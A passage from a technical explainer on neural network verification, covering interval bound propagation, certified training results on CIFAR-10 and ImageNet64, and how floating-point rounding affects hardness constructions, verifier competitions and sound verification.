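The three-point problem also becomes solvable. If we scale the points to −1, 0 and 1, the target function can be 1 strictly between −½ and ½ and −1 elsewhere. IBP can then prove that a single floating-point network is robust at all three points for every radius below ½, which is the limit at this scale. More generally, Hwang and colleagues prove that for every robust classifier of floating-point inputs, there is a network that makes the same predictions on the chosen inputs and that IBP can prove robust. Their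 result doesn't require the score to stay a minimum distance from the threshold.

The theorem covers ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activation functions, if the computer rounds their values correctly. It even holds for the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. A network with this activation function can compute only linear functions in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors make its layers slightly nonlinear.

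Like the earlier theorems, this one doesn't lead to practical networks. There are about 2 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, and they form about 2 × 10¹⁸ intervals. The construction can require a separate subnetwork for each interval, even with only one input.

### Training networks for interval bounds

Certified training searches for suitable weights by lowering a computed upper bound on the worst error in the perturbation ball. *Position* (2025) notes that linear relaxations usually give tighter bounds than intervals. But *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that the loosest bounds have worked best for training because they change more smoothly with the weights. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all the recent leading methods for certified training rely on interval bound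 propagation (IBP).

Training on interval bounds alone makes networks easy to certify but less accurate. The current methods therefore combine the bounds with attacks. One of them, CC-IBP, computes how far the correct class leads each other class under an attack, and IBP's lower bound on the same lead. It then trains on

(1 − α) · (lead under attack) + α · (IBP bound).

Suppose the lead is 3 under attack and the IBP bound is −40. With α = 0.01, the combination is 2.57, so the loose bound has only a small effect. With α = 0.5, it is −18.5, and the bound dominates. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

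De Palma improved CC-IBP by first training a "teacher" network on attacked images, then training the final network to produce internal signals similar to the teacher's while keeping its interval bounds tight. These results are averages over six training runs. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet64 has 1,000.

| Dataset and ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
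|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

The certificates come from branch and bound, which ran for up to 600 seconds per image, not from intervals alone. Certifying the ImageNet64 network took about 12 days. De Palma chose some training settings using the same images used to measure the results, as is common in this field, so the figures may be slightly too high.

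Progress at the larger radius has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues listed the best reported result for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 as 32.04% certified accuracy and 49.49% ordinary accuracy. De Palma's results are only about 3 and 6 percentage points higher, respectively. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at this radius, where networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change do better.

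The teachers show how much the interval bounds contribute. De Palma gave the same verifier the first 500 test images for both kinds of network:

| Dataset and ε | Teacher: accuracy | Teacher: certified | Final network: accuracy | Final network: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 1.2% | 81.55% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 0.0% | 55.13% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 17.4% | 43.78% | 32.6% |
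| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 0.0% | 28.17% | 5.6% |

The accuracy figures are for the full test sets. The CIFAR-10 teacher for ε = 2/255 kept 73.26% accuracy under attack, so it may be robust on many images for which the verifier found no proof. There is far less uncertainty about the final networks. At ε = 8/255, their average accuracy under attack is only 1.35 percentage points above their certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most that much, and any larger improvement would require a more robust network.

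## Do binary encodings survive floating-point arithmetic?

The gadgets and hardness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), such a number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds its leading binary digits. The 32-bit format stores 23 digits of the significand and the 64-bit format stores 52. Neither format stores the first digit, because it is normally 1, so the effective precision is 24 and 53 digits. After each operation, the computer normally rounds the result to the nearest number in the format.

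The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers therefore grow as the numbers get larger. In the 32-bit format, the gap just above 1 is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, while the gap near 0.1 is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. Constructions that use whole numbers and simple fractions mostly survive this rounding, but those that depend on tiny differences or pack many bits into one number do not.

### A step that disappears

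One version of the step gadget computes (ReLU(x + μ) − ReLU(x))/μ, which should be 1 for every x from 0 upwards. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁸. At x = 1, the sum 1 + 10⁻⁸ is less than half a gap above 1, so it rounds to 1. The difference is then 0, and so is the output. Other inputs give other errors:

| x | Exact output | 32-bit output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
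| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A nested version, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x/μ)), computes the same ramp without subtracting two nearly equal numbers. For x ≥ 0, the inner ReLU gives 0, so the output is exactly 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic. A larger μ also reduces the original version's rounding error. With μ = 1/510, which suits ordinary image files, that error is at most about 0.00003 for x between 0 and 1.

The output also depends on the choice of constants. Shamir's ramp, 3(ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)), gives 0.99999994 at x = 1 because ⅓ and ⅔ have no exact binary form. A ramp from ¼ to ¾ with a slope of 2 gives exactly 1.

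### Tests for exact zero

Sälzer and Lange's binary test, b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, should equal 0 only when x is 0 or 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, ½ − x rounds to ½ for every positive x up to 2⁻²⁶ (about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸), so all these values pass the test. They make up about 80% of the 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, because floating-point numbers are densest near 0. Accepting them does little harm in a reduction from 3-SAT, where any tolerance below ⅓ leaves the answer unchanged.

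The test can also reject a signal that should be a bit. Adding ten copies of 0.1 one after another should give 1, but it gives about 1.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.9999999999999999 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the exact test rejects both. If a network computes its bits from such fractions, the query needs a tolerance, or it may miss a satisfying assignment.

Manino and colleagues use the test x − ReLU(2x − 1), which avoids both problems when applied directly to the inputs. For any 32-bit x between 0 and 1, rounding never affects the result, so the result is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. With one such test per variable, the usual reduction from 3-SAT works in 32-bit arithmetic, because every input to the clauses is then exactly 0 or 1. Verification therefore remains NP-hard for 32-bit networks if the number of inputs can grow.

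### How many bits fit in one number

The hardness proof for networks with a single input stores one variable per base-4 digit. Each digit takes two bits, so a 32-bit floating-point number can hold 12 variables and a 64-bit one can hold 26. With 13 variables in the 32-bit format, rounding corrupts the encoding. For example, if the first digit is 3, rounding drops a final 1, while a final 3 rounds up and turns a preceding 1 into a 2.

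The steep parts of the construction fail even sooner. For eight clauses on three variables, the proof uses an ε of about 10⁻⁷⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit format. The 64-bit format can represent it, but ¼ − ε still rounds to ¼, so the ramp between these two points vanishes.

The single-input hardness result requires numbers whose precision grows with the formula. No encoding can make it hold in a fixed format. For example, there are only about 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, so a computer can run a single-input network on all of them. Manino and colleagues used exhaustive checks of this kind to establish the properties of 32-bit functions such as the sine.

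### Formulas as C programs

With the 96 networks they built from formulas with known answers, Manino and colleagues tested whether existing tools can verify networks together with their rounding errors. If sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j, each network's two outputs are

y₁ = 1 − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ) and y₂ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)).

The inputs lie between 0 and 1. The program counts as unsafe if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 21 variables and 126 clauses needs 168 hidden neurons, one for each clause and two for each variable. The C code uses 32-bit numbers and fixes the order of the operations.

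The eight program verifiers were the versions entered in a 2024 software verification competition. Each could use up to 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processor cores per program.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 41 | 24 | 31 |
| ESBMC | 16 | 0 | 80 |
| Pinaka | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| PeSCo | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| 2LS, CPAChecker, DIVINE, UAutomizer (each) | 0 | 0 | 96 |

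Of the 768 runs, 58 gave a correct answer, 34 gave an incorrect one and 676 gave none. CBMC was right in 63% of the cases it decided, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. All its errors were false alarms on unsatisfiable formulas. When the researchers ran the networks on the inputs that CBMC reported, the outputs did not violate the property. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten unsafe programs safe.

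These 96 programs belong to a larger collection of 912, which also covers activation functions, single layers and other networks. An earlier release of the collection exposed a programming error in ESBMC. On the full collection, the 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 incorrect answers and the 2024 version gave none. The number of correct answers rose from 162 in 2024 to 231 in 2025, but the 2025 results also included ten incorrect answers. In 2026, the number of correct answers fell to 114, with none incorrect.

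Specialised neural network verifiers do far better on similar formulas. The SAT ReLU tasks in the 2026 competition had 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved them all. The tasks also exposed errors, as intended. Agate gave 42 incorrect answers, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one. But most of these verifiers analyse networks that compute with real numbers, which is a different problem from the one given to the C verifiers.

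### The real-valued network and the deployed program

A proof about the real-valued network assumes exact arithmetic and covers every real input in the perturbation ball, whereas a proof about the deployed program covers only the inputs that the computer can represent. The second proof must also account for the number format and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues include programs whose order of operations varies between runs, as can happen when many processors share the work. A proof must then cover every output the program might produce for an input.

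Robustness of the real-valued classifier does not imply robustness of the floating-point program, or vice versa. For example, on an L∞ ball of radius 10⁻⁸ around (½, …, ½), the real-valued penalty classifier that encodes a formula is robust only if the formula is unsatisfiable. But the centre is the only point in this ball that the 32-bit format can represent, so the 32-bit program is robust for every formula.

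Conversely, a property can hold for real numbers but fail in the program. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.0000029.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that a complete verifier's answer about a network can be wrong for the program that actually runs.

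Such disagreements seem to be uncommon in networks not designed to cause them. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of competition tasks into C and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 unsafe tasks, at least one counterexample still worked. This check did not cover the tasks that verifiers had proved safe.

Rounding has also complicated the scoring of the competitions. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then allowing violations to be off by 10⁻⁶. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong, and the number of incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495. One tool, SobolBox, produced 437 of the 495. The SAT ReLU results did not change, as we would expect from the wide gap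 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, because a property that holds exactly may fail once its constraints are loosened. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the original constraints exactly, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the same software. If the output misses the required violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

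### Accounting for rounding

Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding either accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations.

Bit-precise reasoning is accurate because it represents each floating-point operation by its exact effect on the bits, so the result applies to the program as it runs. It takes much more computation, as ESBMC's many undecided cases suggest. The verifier also needs an exact description of the program. The C99 standard, for example, leaves the accuracy of floating-point operations to each implementation, so the same code may behave differently on another system.

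Verifiers that compute intervals can use outward rounding, a conservative method that rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after each operation, so the interval always contains the exact result. For the step gadget with μ = 10⁻⁸ at x = 1, the first sum lies between 1 and about 1.00000012. Subtracting 1 and dividing by μ gives an output between 0 and about 11.9. This interval contains both the exact output, 1, and the computed one, 0, but is too wide to be useful.

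A verifier that rounds outward can still miss the program's output if the program adds numbers in a different order. A verifier that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right gets exactly 1, without rounding. A 32-bit program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for programs whose order of operations can vary.

Requiring a margin wider than the rounding error solves this problem, provided the error bound holds for every order of addition. When a 32-bit program adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. If each class score can be off by at most E, a proof that the correct class leads by more than 2E in exact arithmetic also holds for the program.

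The SAT ReLU networks have such a margin. With 144 variables, y₂ is computed by adding 288 numbers between 0 and 1, so its rounding error is at most about 0.005. Every input that passes the test is therefore within about 0.005 of a list of bits, well inside the limit of ⅓. If the formula is unsatisfiable, one of its clauses is false for those bits and lowers y₁ to about 0.015 or less, far below the required 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the signals at a satisfying assignment are all whole numbers, which the program adds without error. The known answers are therefore correct for the 32-bit programs as well as for the real-valued networks.

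Margins are harder to guarantee in deep networks because later layers can magnify rounding errors. The margin of the rescaled penalty classifier with small weights also shrinks with the radius of the ball.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. Its numbers are evenly spaced, which keeps rounding errors within a known limit. Additions are exact and give the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the format's range.

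The hidden layers of a binarized network have the same advantage even with floating-point numbers. They add values of −1 and +1, and the 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so a neuron can have more than 16 million inputs before its sum needs rounding. Only the first layer and batch normalisation, which involve fractions, need a margin. In the earlier example of a neuron with a threshold of 0.9, the nearest possible sum is 1. Batch normalisation turns this sum into 0.025, and a rounding error of around 10⁻⁸ is far too small to change its sign.
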